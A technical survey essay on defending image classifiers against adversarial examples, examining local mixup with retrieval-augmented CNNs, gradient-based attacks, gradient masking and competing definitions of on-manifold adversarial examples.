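# Local mixup and manifold-based data augmentation as defences against adversarial examples

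## Adversarial examples, the data manifold and mixup

Local mixup trains an image classifier on blends of similar training examples. It takes the vectors that the network computes from a few neighbouring images, averages them with random weights, and averages the images' labels with the same weights. A classifier can make errors in the gaps between its training examples, and an attacker can search those gaps for images that fool it. Zhao and Cho (2018) introduced local mixup in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples* and argued that training on blends of neighbours fills the gaps and so deals with these errors.

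Their design combines local mixup with a retrieval-augmented convolutional network (RaCNN), which looks up stored images close to the input and classifies a blend of their features instead of the input itself. Zhao and Cho (2019) presented a revised version, *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks against Adversarial Examples*, at the computer vision conference CVPR, with more attacks and the same claim.

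Nobody should take the claim on trust, mostly because so many other defences have failed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that few defences had withstood attackers who knew how they worked, and that other researchers soon refuted most papers proposing one. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all thirteen published defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. RaCNN was not among the thirteen, so these failures are only indirect grounds for doubting it, but a feature of its design makes the comparison reasonable. Explaining why requires some definitions.

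### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, while its true label stays the same. For a classifier f and an image x with true label y, it is an image x′ such that the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is small and f(x′) ≠ y. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, so that f(x′) = t, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

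Smallness does a lot of work in this definition. Nobody can ask a person to relabel every perturbed image, so researchers fix a limit small enough that the label surely has not changed, and let the attacker do anything within it. To a computer an image is a list of numbers, and there are two common ways to measure how far one list is from another:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. A limit of 8/255, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, is usual for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, so the limit lets every number move by up to eight levels.
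- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them up, take the root. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 numbers in all. Moving every one of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74.

Under an L2 limit of 1.5, an attacker could change two of the 3,072 numbers all the way from 0 to 1 and leave the others alone, which the L-infinity limit of 8/255 forbids. Zhao and Cho use a third measure, a normalised L2 distance, which is the average squared change per number with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A distance as small as 4 × 10⁻⁴ on this scale corresponds to a typical change of 0.02, or about five brightness levels.

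A threat model states what an attacker may do, including the norm and limit on the perturbation, and what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and anything else the attack needs. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network that may also work on the target. Grey-box access is anything in between, so the term must be defined each time it is used. Zhao and Cho use it to mean that the attacker has access to the entire system except the retrieval engine and its stored images.

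*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey written from the defender's side, gives a typical example of a fully specified threat model, in which white-box attacks use gradients or approximations to them and perturbations have an L2 norm below 1.5. A claim of robustness means little without a specified threat model, since almost any classifier fails if the attacker can change the input enough.

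### How the attacks work

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why tiny changes to an image matter, and uses it to construct an attack. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If each value changes by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the effects add up. With n values and weights of average size m, the sum rises by εmn, so the same limit ε allows a larger total change in a larger image. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the sum rises by about 96 times the average weight size, although no single value changes by more than about 3% of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

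A network has no single set of weights on its pixels, so the attack uses the gradient instead. Training minimises a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a network with parameters θ gives the true label y a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives for each pixel value how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes one step of full size:

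x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

One step works well only if the loss surface is nearly flat over the whole step. An iterative version, iFGSM, splits ε into several equal steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Projected gradient descent, PGD, goes further. It starts from a random point within the limit and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Proj pulls the image back inside the limit. For the L-infinity norm that is plain clipping. Say a pixel value starts at brightness level 100 and the limit is eight levels. If the next step would take it to 109, the projection puts it back at 108. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much worse points than PGD does. They granted that isolated worse points might exist; their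 guess was that gradients would rarely lead anyone there.

FGSM and PGD increase the loss as much as they can within a fixed limit on the size of the change, while other attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proposes an attack of the same name that treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the current image, steps to the closest one, and repeats until the label changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduces the Carlini-Wagner attack, which maximises a loss minus c times the size of the change, and searches for the c that gives the smallest successful change.

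Zhao and Cho also ran two less common attacks. L-BFGS, named after a numerical optimiser, solves much the same problem as DeepFool but keeps the image inside a box defined by the training examples. The Boundary attack needs only the classifier's final decision, not its gradients. It starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, which may be far from the original, and moves towards the original in steps, rejecting any step that makes the classifier correct or doesn't bring the image closer.

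### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on the attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and to their FGSM versions, which they regenerated as the network changed. Mądry and colleagues later wrote down the general objective:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance every δ whose L-infinity norm is at most 8/255. The inner maximum finds the perturbation in S that gives the highest loss, which is the problem an attacker tries to solve. E averages this worst-case loss over the data, and the outer minimum chooses the network's parameters to minimise that average. In practice, a training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the network on the perturbed copies.

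This objective offers a guarantee that most defences lack. If the worst loss within S is small for an image, no permitted attack on that image can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses the worst loss that PGD finds, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that search. Training is also slow, because each PGD step requires another pass through the network.

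### The data manifold

Local mixup never runs an attack during training. The case for it is geometric.

A greyscale image of a handwritten 3 with 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it is one point in a 784-dimensional space. Rotating the digit by one degree changes most of the numbers a little, which moves the point. As the digit keeps turning, the point traces a curve. Although the space has 784 dimensions, a single number, the angle, is enough to locate an image on the curve. If the thickness of the stroke also varies, the curve widens into a surface. An image made of 784 random numbers would almost never lie on that surface and would almost always look like static.

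The data manifold generalises that surface to a low-dimensional set on or near which the natural images of a task are assumed to lie. For photographs, nobody can specify this set exactly. Zhao and Cho define it as a manifold on which the training examples lie, and they use a stored collection of examples as a stand-in for it. They use the retrieval step for adversarial examples that leave the manifold and local mixup for those that stay on it. They attribute errors on the manifold to the sparsity of training examples and the classifier's erratic behaviour between them.

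The rotating digit also suggests why "local" might matter. A straight line between two points on a curve stays near the curve only when the points are close together. Averaging an upright 3 with one turned by 40 degrees, pixel by pixel, gives two faint 3s on top of each other rather than a 3 turned by 20 degrees, and this image lies well off the curve. Averaging two 3s that are a couple of degrees apart gives a slightly blurred 3, which is close to the curve.

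### Mixup

The original mixup ignores closeness altogether. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two training examples at random, (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ), and train on the pair

(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ)

Here each y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, and λ is a random weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose xᵢ is a cat with label (1, 0), xⱼ is a dog with label (0, 1), and λ is 0.7. A pixel with value 0.9 in the cat picture and 0.2 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Doing this for every pixel gives a clear cat with a faint dog over it. The label becomes (0.7, 0.3), a soft label, meaning one that spreads probability over several classes. The usual cross-entropy loss is lowest on this image when the network predicts 70% cat and 30% dog, so assigning nearly all the probability to cat increases the loss.

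Mixup draws the weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where α controls how strongly the images are mixed. At α = 1, every value of λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. When α is small, most draws fall near 0 or 1, so most blends are close to one of the two original images. As α goes to zero, mixup reduces to ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues motivated mixup by noting that minimising the average loss over n examples constrains the network only at those n points, which a large network can memorise. Standard augmentation adds nearby examples by flipping or slightly rotating each image, but someone has to know which changes are harmless, and every variant keeps the label of its original. Mixup can be used without this knowledge, and it also adds examples between classes. With ten classes of equal size, about nine in ten random pairs combine images from different classes. The network's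 output should then change at a steady rate along the line from one image to the other, which Zhang and colleagues expected to reduce its oscillations away from the training points.

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, and here is a method that trains for linearity in order to reduce them. I don't think the two positions collide, 

because they concern different slopes. Two photographs are far apart compared with any usual perturbation limit, so a network that shifts steadily from "cat" to "dog" over the whole distance changes little within the limit. The trouble that Goodfellow and colleagues described comes from steep slopes in directions that lead towards no other training image. Mixup flattens the lines it trains on, and whether the flattening spreads to other directions is a separate question. Local mixup keeps the recipe but blends only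 near neighbours, several at a time.

### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, with knowledge of how that defence works. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace this design work, because for any fixed attack someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. Two techniques are common in adaptive attacks. Expectation over Transformation is used against defences that make random choices, and averages the gradient over many draws of the randomness. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation is used against defences with a step that has no usable gradient. It runs the real step forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

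Such techniques are meant to expose gradient masking. A defence masks its gradients when they no longer lead towards adversarial examples, although those examples still exist. FGSM and PGD then fail to find them, and the classifier looks robust. Tramèr and colleagues give the simple case of an undefended network whose final scores are rounded very finely. Every gradient becomes zero or undefined, yet the network is as easy to fool as before, and an attacker can recover the slope by comparing the scores of slightly different images.

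In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three ways a defence can cause this by design. Gradients may be missing or wrong because a step is not differentiable, they may be random because the defence is, or they may vanish or explode in a very deep computation. One warning sign is that a gradient-based attack does no better than one without gradients. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) includes this among its checks.

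RaCNN's retrieval engine is non-differentiable. A small change to the input either leaves the list of neighbours unchanged or swaps one stored image for another, so an attacker has no gradient to follow through this step. Zhao and Cho mention this in a footnote as a further contribution to robustness. It may equally be gradient masking, in which case an attacker with a good approximation of the lookup could get around it, and that part of the protection would not be due to local mixup.

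## What counts as an on-manifold adversarial example

Zhao and Cho rely on local mixup to defend against adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold. Testing this defence requires deciding which misclassified images count as on-manifold adversarial examples. This is hard even when the manifold is known, because moving an image far enough along it can produce an image of something else.

### A definition without a pixel limit

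The usual safeguard for the true label, a limit on pixel changes, works badly on the manifold. Tilting a handwritten 5 changes many pixels by a lot and leaves it a 5, whereas one short stroke can close its lower curve and make it a 6. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore replaced the pixel limit with a condition on the true distribution of the data. Write p(y | x̃) for the probability that the image x̃ has label y, given how real images and their labels arise. For an image x with label y, a perturbed version x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

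f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the classifier f gets wrong although the original label is still the most probable one. The image must lie on the manifold because p is defined only for images that the data distribution could produce.

Suppose an attacker starts from a 5 and bends its lower curve until the classifier answers "6". If 60 out of 100 people who drew that exact shape meant a 5, the classifier has made an error and the attacker has found an adversarial example. If the attacker bends the curve further, so that only 30 of the 100 meant a 5, then "6" is the right answer and the new shape is not an adversarial example, because the attacker has changed the digit itself.

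This matters beyond handwriting because it bears on an argument by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, who used an invented dataset to claim that no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Stutz and colleagues checked a two-feature version of that dataset. The label is +1 or −1. The first feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the second follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +3 for the label +1 and −3 for the label −1. The attacker may shift the second feature by 6, which moves a typical +1 example from 3 to −3. But a point at −3 almost certainly has the label −1, with odds of about seven million to one even if the first feature still favours +1. The shifted point is therefore not an adversarial example under the definition above, and the supposed conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears. Stutz and colleagues grant that other definitions may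 lead to other conclusions.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, object to a fixed perturbation limit for a similar reason. In one of their examples, two points with different labels lie 0.2 apart, and another such pair lies 1.1 apart. The close pair rules out any limit above 0.1, although the distant pair would allow 0.55. They propose that a classifier should keep its label constant around a point for as far as the Bayes classifier does. The Bayes classifier is the ideal classifier that always picks the most probable label.

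Both proposals need the true distribution, which nobody has for photographs. Every experiment on real images puts something else in its place.

### Two spheres

Researchers know the manifold exactly when they generate the data themselves. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each data point is a random point on one of the spheres, and its label is the sphere it lies on.

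They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million fresh points from each sphere, where it made no errors. Then they ran PGD, but rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre after every step, which kept it on its sphere and preserved its true label. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

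Errors can be this rare and this close because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction one calls north. A polar cap that holds 1% of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, where most of the other points are. A cap is also the arrangement that keeps the errors furthest from everything else on average. From this, Gilmer and colleagues derived a limit that holds for every classifier of the spheres. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

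Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, that is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate would have to drop to roughly two in a million.

Zhao and Cho attribute on-manifold errors to sparse training examples, but the results on the spheres only partly support this. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, had on-manifold errors when trained on a million points, although 20 million test points revealed none. With an unlimited supply of training points, it learned a perfect boundary. More data therefore eliminated the errors in the network whose shape suited the problem, but the ordinary network still had errors everywhere after seeing 50 million points.

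The errors aren't inevitable either. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same spheres. The classifier links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2. Random points on the inner sphere are about √2 apart, so they form one tightly linked group, while points on the outer sphere stay isolated. A small perturbation does not change this pattern. Nearest-neighbour classification fails on the outer sphere because an outer point is generally closer to inner points than to other outer ones.

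It is doubtful how much of this carries over to images. For MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data, with an average distance of 6.59 from a data point to the nearest error. For a plain convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, that average distance was 1.3. So on MNIST, unlike on the spheres, a classifier could in principle become far more robust without becoming more accurate.

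### Searching a latent space

For real images, Stutz and colleagues used a generative model as a stand-in for the manifold. An encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, its latent code z = enc(x), and a decoder turns a code back into an image. If the decoder only ever draws plausible images, an attacker can search among the codes and get plausible images back. The attack solves

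max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

Here L is the classifier's loss, ζ is the change to the code, and η is the limit on that change, set at 0.3. Each code has ten numbers, and a number that starts at 0.5 may end anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The attack decodes the changed code, classifies the image, backpropagates through the classifier and the decoder, and adjusts ζ. It repeats this up to 40 times, stopping when the predicted label changes.

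The encoder and decoder came from VAE-GANs, which combine a variational autoencoder (VAE) with a generative adversarial network (GAN). The VAE part learns to compress and rebuild images. The GAN part adds another network, trained to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones, which pushes the decoder to produce more realistic images. The formula allows a 5 to become a 6, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, since a decoder trained only on 5s should produce only 5s. When they used a single model for all classes, some of the attacks still crossed into another class, even with η reduced to 0.1.

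They ran the attack on four datasets. They made one of these, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Since they wrote the program that draws the letters, they had a perfect decoder for this dataset. The others were EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (faces, classified as male or female). On-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. Ordinary attacks add what looks like random noise, whereas the latent search took the tail off an 8 or the collar off a pullover.

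### How far ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also tested whether ordinary PGD examples leave the manifold. On FONTS, they held the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the drawing program settings that bring its output closest to the adversarial image. The distance to that closest output is the distance to the manifold. The closest output was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved away from the manifold at nearly a right angle.

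EMNIST has no such program, so they took 50 nearest neighbours, drew vectors to them from the original image, and used least squares to find the point closest to the adversarial image in the subspace those vectors span. The adversarial image's distance from the subspace was again about as large as the whole perturbation. On-manifold examples from the latent search were clearly closer to the subspace.

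The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because plain noise would also leave the manifold almost at a right angle. An EMNIST image has 784 pixels, and a random direction in 784 dimensions has on average only about 6% of its squared length inside any given 50-dimensional subspace. The comparison with the latent search is more informative, because the examples from that search usually change the image more and still end up closer to the subspace.

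Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why FGSM and PGD leave the manifold. If training has made the loss constant along the manifold around x, the gradient at x is perpendicular to the manifold, so attacks that follow the gradient move x off it. This is a strong assumption, though, because a loss that is constant along the manifold rules out on-manifold errors near x.

### Is on-manifold robustness just generalisation?

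An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the data distribution could have produced and that the classifier gets wrong. Stutz and colleagues conclude that such an example is an ordinary test error found by searching, and that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization".

To test this, they trained the same network on between 250 and 40,000 images, five times for each size. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of the latent attack both fell, and on FONTS and EMNIST they fell closely together. The success rate of ordinary PGD barely changed, except on networks that had undergone adversarial training. They found the same pattern with other architectures and with L2 attacks, though L2 attacks generally had lower success rates.

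On Fashion-MNIST, the success rate tracked test error less closely. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the VAE-GANs, whose images were not close enough to the real clothing images that the classifier gets wrong. This is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for almost any weak result. On CelebA, most of the supposedly on-manifold faces were unrealistic, yet the success rate still fell with test error. If the correlation appears even when the images are poor, it can't show that the images lie on the manifold.

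The spheres qualify the claim further. Gilmer and colleagues' network had a test error too low to measure, yet practically every point was close to an on-manifold error. Their theorem supports Stutz and colleagues' claim that fewer errors mean a greater distance to the nearest one, at least on the spheres, but even a large reduction in errors adds little distance. "Essentially generalization" correctly describes on-manifold examples, but a classifier with an excellent test score may still fail against someone who searches for its remaining errors.

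If local mixup repairs errors on the manifold, it should lower both the test error and the success rate of latent attacks. Success against FGSM or PGD would be evidence of a different effect, since those attacks mostly produce examples off the manifold.

### Different manifolds, different answers

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* treats on-manifold attacks as a harder way to fool a classifier than ordinary attacks. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite view in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They ran PGD on pixels and on the latent codes of generative models, then compared the classifiers' remaining accuracy. The largest dataset they used was ImageNet.

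| Dataset and training | Accuracy under pixel PGD | Accuracy under latent PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than pixel attacks. The gap is very large for networks adversarially trained on pixel attacks. For standard networks, the latent attack was slightly stronger on CIFAR-10 and slightly weaker on the other two datasets.

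The comparison isn't fair in either direction, because limits on pixels and latent codes have no common scale. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent limit based on the quality of the generated images, and they acknowledge that a decoded image can lie far from the original. A pixel attack allowed to move the image that far would also succeed more often.

They therefore ran another test in which both attacks had the same L2 limit. For each class, they computed the directions in which the training images vary most, which they called on-manifold, and those in which the images vary least, which they called off-manifold. A standard CIFAR-10 network had 12% accuracy under an attack confined to the 500 most variable directions and 22% under one confined to the 500 least variable.

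*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports the reverse for CIFAR-10. Its attack also uses PGD, but projects each step either onto a flat local approximation of the manifold or off it. The off-manifold examples were much closer to the original image than the on-manifold ones, and only slightly farther from it than those from an unrestricted attack.

I suspect the two results differ mainly because they use different manifolds. Xiao and colleagues gave on-manifold and off-manifold attacks 500 directions each. If the manifold is low-dimensional, an attacker who leaves it has nearly all 3,072 directions to choose from, far more than one who stays on it, and an equal split removes that advantage. But a flat 500-dimensional space fixed for a whole class is a crude approximation of a curved surface, and most points in it are probably not natural images.

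An on-manifold attack may also change the correct label. In one example from the *Dimpled Manifold* experiments, the attack turns a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings. If the result really looks like a bird, a classifier that answers "bird" has made no error. This is the same problem as with the 5 and the 6, and using a flat approximation of the manifold does not rule it out.

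A poor generator causes a different problem. If the decoder produces a smeared face and the classifier gets it wrong, the error counts as a successful attack, even though the image may lie well off the true manifold. Even on FONTS, some letters from the learned decoder had irregular shapes that the real drawing program could not produce. A simple check is to classify dec(z) before changing the code, since any errors there come from the decoder, not the attack.

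### Attacks with diffusion models

Diffusion models generate far better images than the VAE-GANs of 2018, which should make them a better stand-in for the manifold. They learn to remove noise from images, and they generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. But *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) notes that a diffusion model's noise space is not low-dimensional, unlike the latent space of a VAE or a GAN, which parameterises the manifold. Changing the noise therefore does not confine an attacker to a thin surface in the way that changing a VAE or GAN's latent code does.

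The obvious attack adds the classifier's gradient at every denoising step to steer the image towards a wrong label. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) found that the result differs from the image the model would otherwise have generated only by a barely visible perturbation, much as in an ordinary pixel attack. They hypothesise that the diffusion model pulls the image towards natural images while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest region that it misclassifies, so the image ends up just off the manifold. Averaging the gradient over rotated, shifted and cropped copies of the image weakens these perturbations. On its own, this did not produce natural errors either, and they suspect that the guidance then pushes images off the manifold.

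NatADiff, the paper's own attack, adds guidance towards pictures that contain both classes, using a text prompt that names both, such as a banana and a burger. It also repeatedly adds some noise back and removes it, to help the picture recover. Against ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the version that picks a target class similar to the true one succeeded 99.3% of the time. The same pictures fooled nine classifiers 68.2% of the time on average, compared with 45.7% for the obvious attack.

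It is less clear whether NatADiff's pictures lie on the manifold. Collins and colleagues compared them with ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong, using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ. With randomly chosen target classes and ResNet-50, NatADiff scored 77.3 and the obvious attack 92.4, so NatADiff's pictures were closer to natural errors. With similar classes as targets, NatADiff's were slightly further away, at 95.9 against 92.7. Random targets also took the pictures further from ordinary ImageNet photographs than similar targets did, at 66.5 against 48.9. Against ViT-H, the largest classifier they tested, random targets led to visible artefacts, which they say inflated the success rate.

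This measure compares whole collections of pictures, so it can't show whether a single picture is on the manifold or what its correct label is. A picture made from a prompt for a banana and a burger may well show both, in which case "banana" is hardly an error.

Other recent attacks use only part of a diffusion model, or none of it. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searches the latent space of the VAE inside Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and penalises pixel changes above 16/255. Images made by attacking ResNet-50 fooled nine classifiers 89.9% of the time on average. Shaar and colleagues describe the changes as aligned with the image manifold because the decoder favours smooth, large-scale variations. Smoothness doesn't guarantee that an image lies on the manifold, since a smooth blotch of colour across a face can be as unnatural as static.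 The method also has to blur the change to the latent code every ten steps to keep artefacts from building up.

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, leave the generator's manifold on purpose. They use an autoencoder and see only the classifier's final decisions. They argue that a search restricted to decoded images has too few directions to move in and loses fine detail whenever it rebuilds a picture. So they decode the original code z and the altered code z′, take the difference, and add it to the untouched image:

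x̃ = x + dec(z′) − dec(z)

This keeps the detail of the original photograph and can as much as double the number of dimensions searched. But the decoder may not be able to produce the resulting image, x̃, so x̃ may be off-manifold even when the generator defines the manifold and the search runs in its latent space.

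## How local mixup builds its training examples

Attacks that search a latent space approximate the data manifold with a generative model. RaCNN doesn't have one, so Zhao and Cho approximate the manifold around any input with blends of the few stored images most like it. RaCNN classifies one of these blends in place of the input, and local mixup trains it on many others.

### How RaCNN classifies an image

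RaCNN consists of a retrieval engine and three neural networks:

- φ′ turns an image into a vector for the lookup. To make it, Zhao and Cho trained an ordinary classifier, removed its last layers and froze the rest.
- φ turns an image into the features that RaCNN blends. For CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, these are vectors of 256 numbers.
- g takes a blend and outputs the class probabilities.

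Classifying an image x takes four steps.

1. The retrieval engine finds the K stored images x′₁, …, x′_K with the smallest distance ‖φ′(x) − φ′(x′)‖². Zhao and Cho set K to 5 or 10.

2. The network φ computes the features of these neighbours. All their possible weighted averages form the convex hull

 C = { Σ αₖ φ(x′ₖ) : every αₖ ≥ 0 and Σ αₖ = 1 }

Two neighbours define a line segment, and three define a triangle. Ten neighbours define a shape with at most nine dimensions in a 256-dimensional feature space.

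3. An attention mechanism picks one point in the hull. It scores each neighbour against the input and turns the scores into weights:

 βₖ = φ(x′ₖ)ᵀ U φ(x), αₖ = exp(βₖ) / Σⱼ exp(βⱼ)

 U is a matrix that training adjusts. Scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1, for example, give weights of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

4. The classifier g receives the weighted average P(x) = Σ αₖ φ(x′ₖ) and outputs its prediction.

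The input's own features, φ(x), never reach g. They only affect the weights, so an attacker has to change either the list of neighbours or the weights on them.

P(x) is generally not the point of the hull closest to φ(x), although Zhao and Cho call step 3 a projection onto the manifold. Finding the closest point would require a separate optimisation for every image, which they considered too much computation. They train the attention weights for classification accuracy instead, and nothing in the formula keeps P(x) near φ(x). They also acknowledge that the hull may approximate the manifold poorly in some places, and do not claim to have solved the problem of off-manifold examples.

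For SVHN, the stored images are a separate set of 531,000. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they are the training images, so a training image's nearest neighbour will normally be its own stored copy. The 2018 paper does not mention excluding that copy. If it stays in, attention could learn during training to rely on a copy that new images don't have.

On ImageNet, Zhao and Cho used a single frozen network for both φ′ and φ, which cut the training time. Their 2019 version adds the option to retrieve many more than K neighbours and form the hull from K of them chosen at random. This takes extra computation, and they used it against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

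### The mixing step

Ordinary training gives g only the point that attention picks from each hull. Zhao and Cho expected g to make errors in the rest of the hull, so they added local mixup to train it there.

A mixing step also starts with K retrieved neighbours, but ignores the attention weights. It draws α₁, …, α_K at random, uniformly over all the allowed combinations, and trains g on the pair

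(Σ αₖ φ(x′ₖ), Σ αₖ y′ₖ)

where y′ₖ is the label of the k-th neighbour. The label of x itself is not part of the target.

Say the neighbours are two cats and a dog, and each has only two features:

| Neighbour | Features | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| Cat | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.3 |
| Dog | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.2 |

The first feature of the blend is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.78, and the second is 0.42. The two cats have a combined weight of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the dog has a weight of 0.2, so g trains on the point (0.78, 0.42) with the target 80% cat and 20% dog.

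If the third neighbour is also a cat, the target is 100% cat whatever the weights, so local mixup produces a hard label and g learns to give the same answer throughout the hull. This should happen often, because retrieval is meant to find similar images. If each neighbour had an independent 95% chance of being a cat, five neighbours would all be cats 77% of the time, and ten neighbours 60% of the time. Global mixup, by contrast, gives most pairs a soft label.

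Each training update combines N_CE gradient steps on the ordinary classification loss with N_MU steps on mixed pairs. Zhao and Cho compared N_MU = 5 with N_MU = 0, which switches local mixup off. The 2018 paper gives no value for N_CE, so the ratio between the two kinds of step is unclear.

### Drawing the weights

The allowed combinations of K weights form a shape called a simplex. For K = 3 it is a triangle, and each corner gives all the weight to one neighbour. For K = 2 it is a line segment, and drawing the weights uniformly from it is the same as ordinary mixup with α = 1.

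Picking K random numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their sum gives weights that add up to one but are not uniformly distributed. The Stack Overflow post *sample uniformly at random from an n dimensional unit simplex* notes that this procedure favours less extreme values. One neighbour gets more than half the weight only if its number is larger than all the others combined. With three neighbours, that happens in 50% of such draws, whereas one neighbour gets more than half the weight in 75% of uniform draws. With five neighbours, the figures are 4% and 31%. With these weights, local mixup would train g mostly near the middle of the hull and hardly ever near its corners.

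Zhao and Cho avoid this with the Kraemer algorithm. As described in a MathGroup Archive post (2008), it cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at K − 1 random points and uses the lengths of the K pieces as the weights. Cuts at 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weights in the cat and dog example. PyPI's *Simsam* package includes the algorithm as its uniform method, alongside a naive method labelled biased. SAS's *Generate uniform data in a simplex* (2012) describes another method, which uses random draws from an exponential distribution.

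When K is large, even a uniform draw rarely puts nearly all the weight on one neighbour. With ten neighbours, the largest weight averages 0.29 and exceeds one half in only 2% of draws. The attention mechanism can put nearly all the weight on one neighbour, so a network with K = 10 may classify images at points that the mixing steps seldom produced during training.

### Manifold intrusion

Another reason to blend only neighbours is that blends of distant examples can have wrong labels. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, named this problem manifold intrusion, which occurs when a mixed example lands where real data have a different label from its mixed label.

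A machine might sort bananas by a ripeness score from 0 to 10. It should reject green bananas, which score about 1, and brown ones, which score about 9, and accept yellow ones, which score about 5. Mixing a green and a brown banana in equal parts gives a blend that scores about 5 but is labelled "reject", because both originals are. Real bananas with that score should be accepted, and no classifier can fit both labels. Guo and colleagues therefore describe this kind of conflict, called manifold intrusion, as a form of underfitting. Blending only bananas whose scores differ by less than 2 would prevent it.

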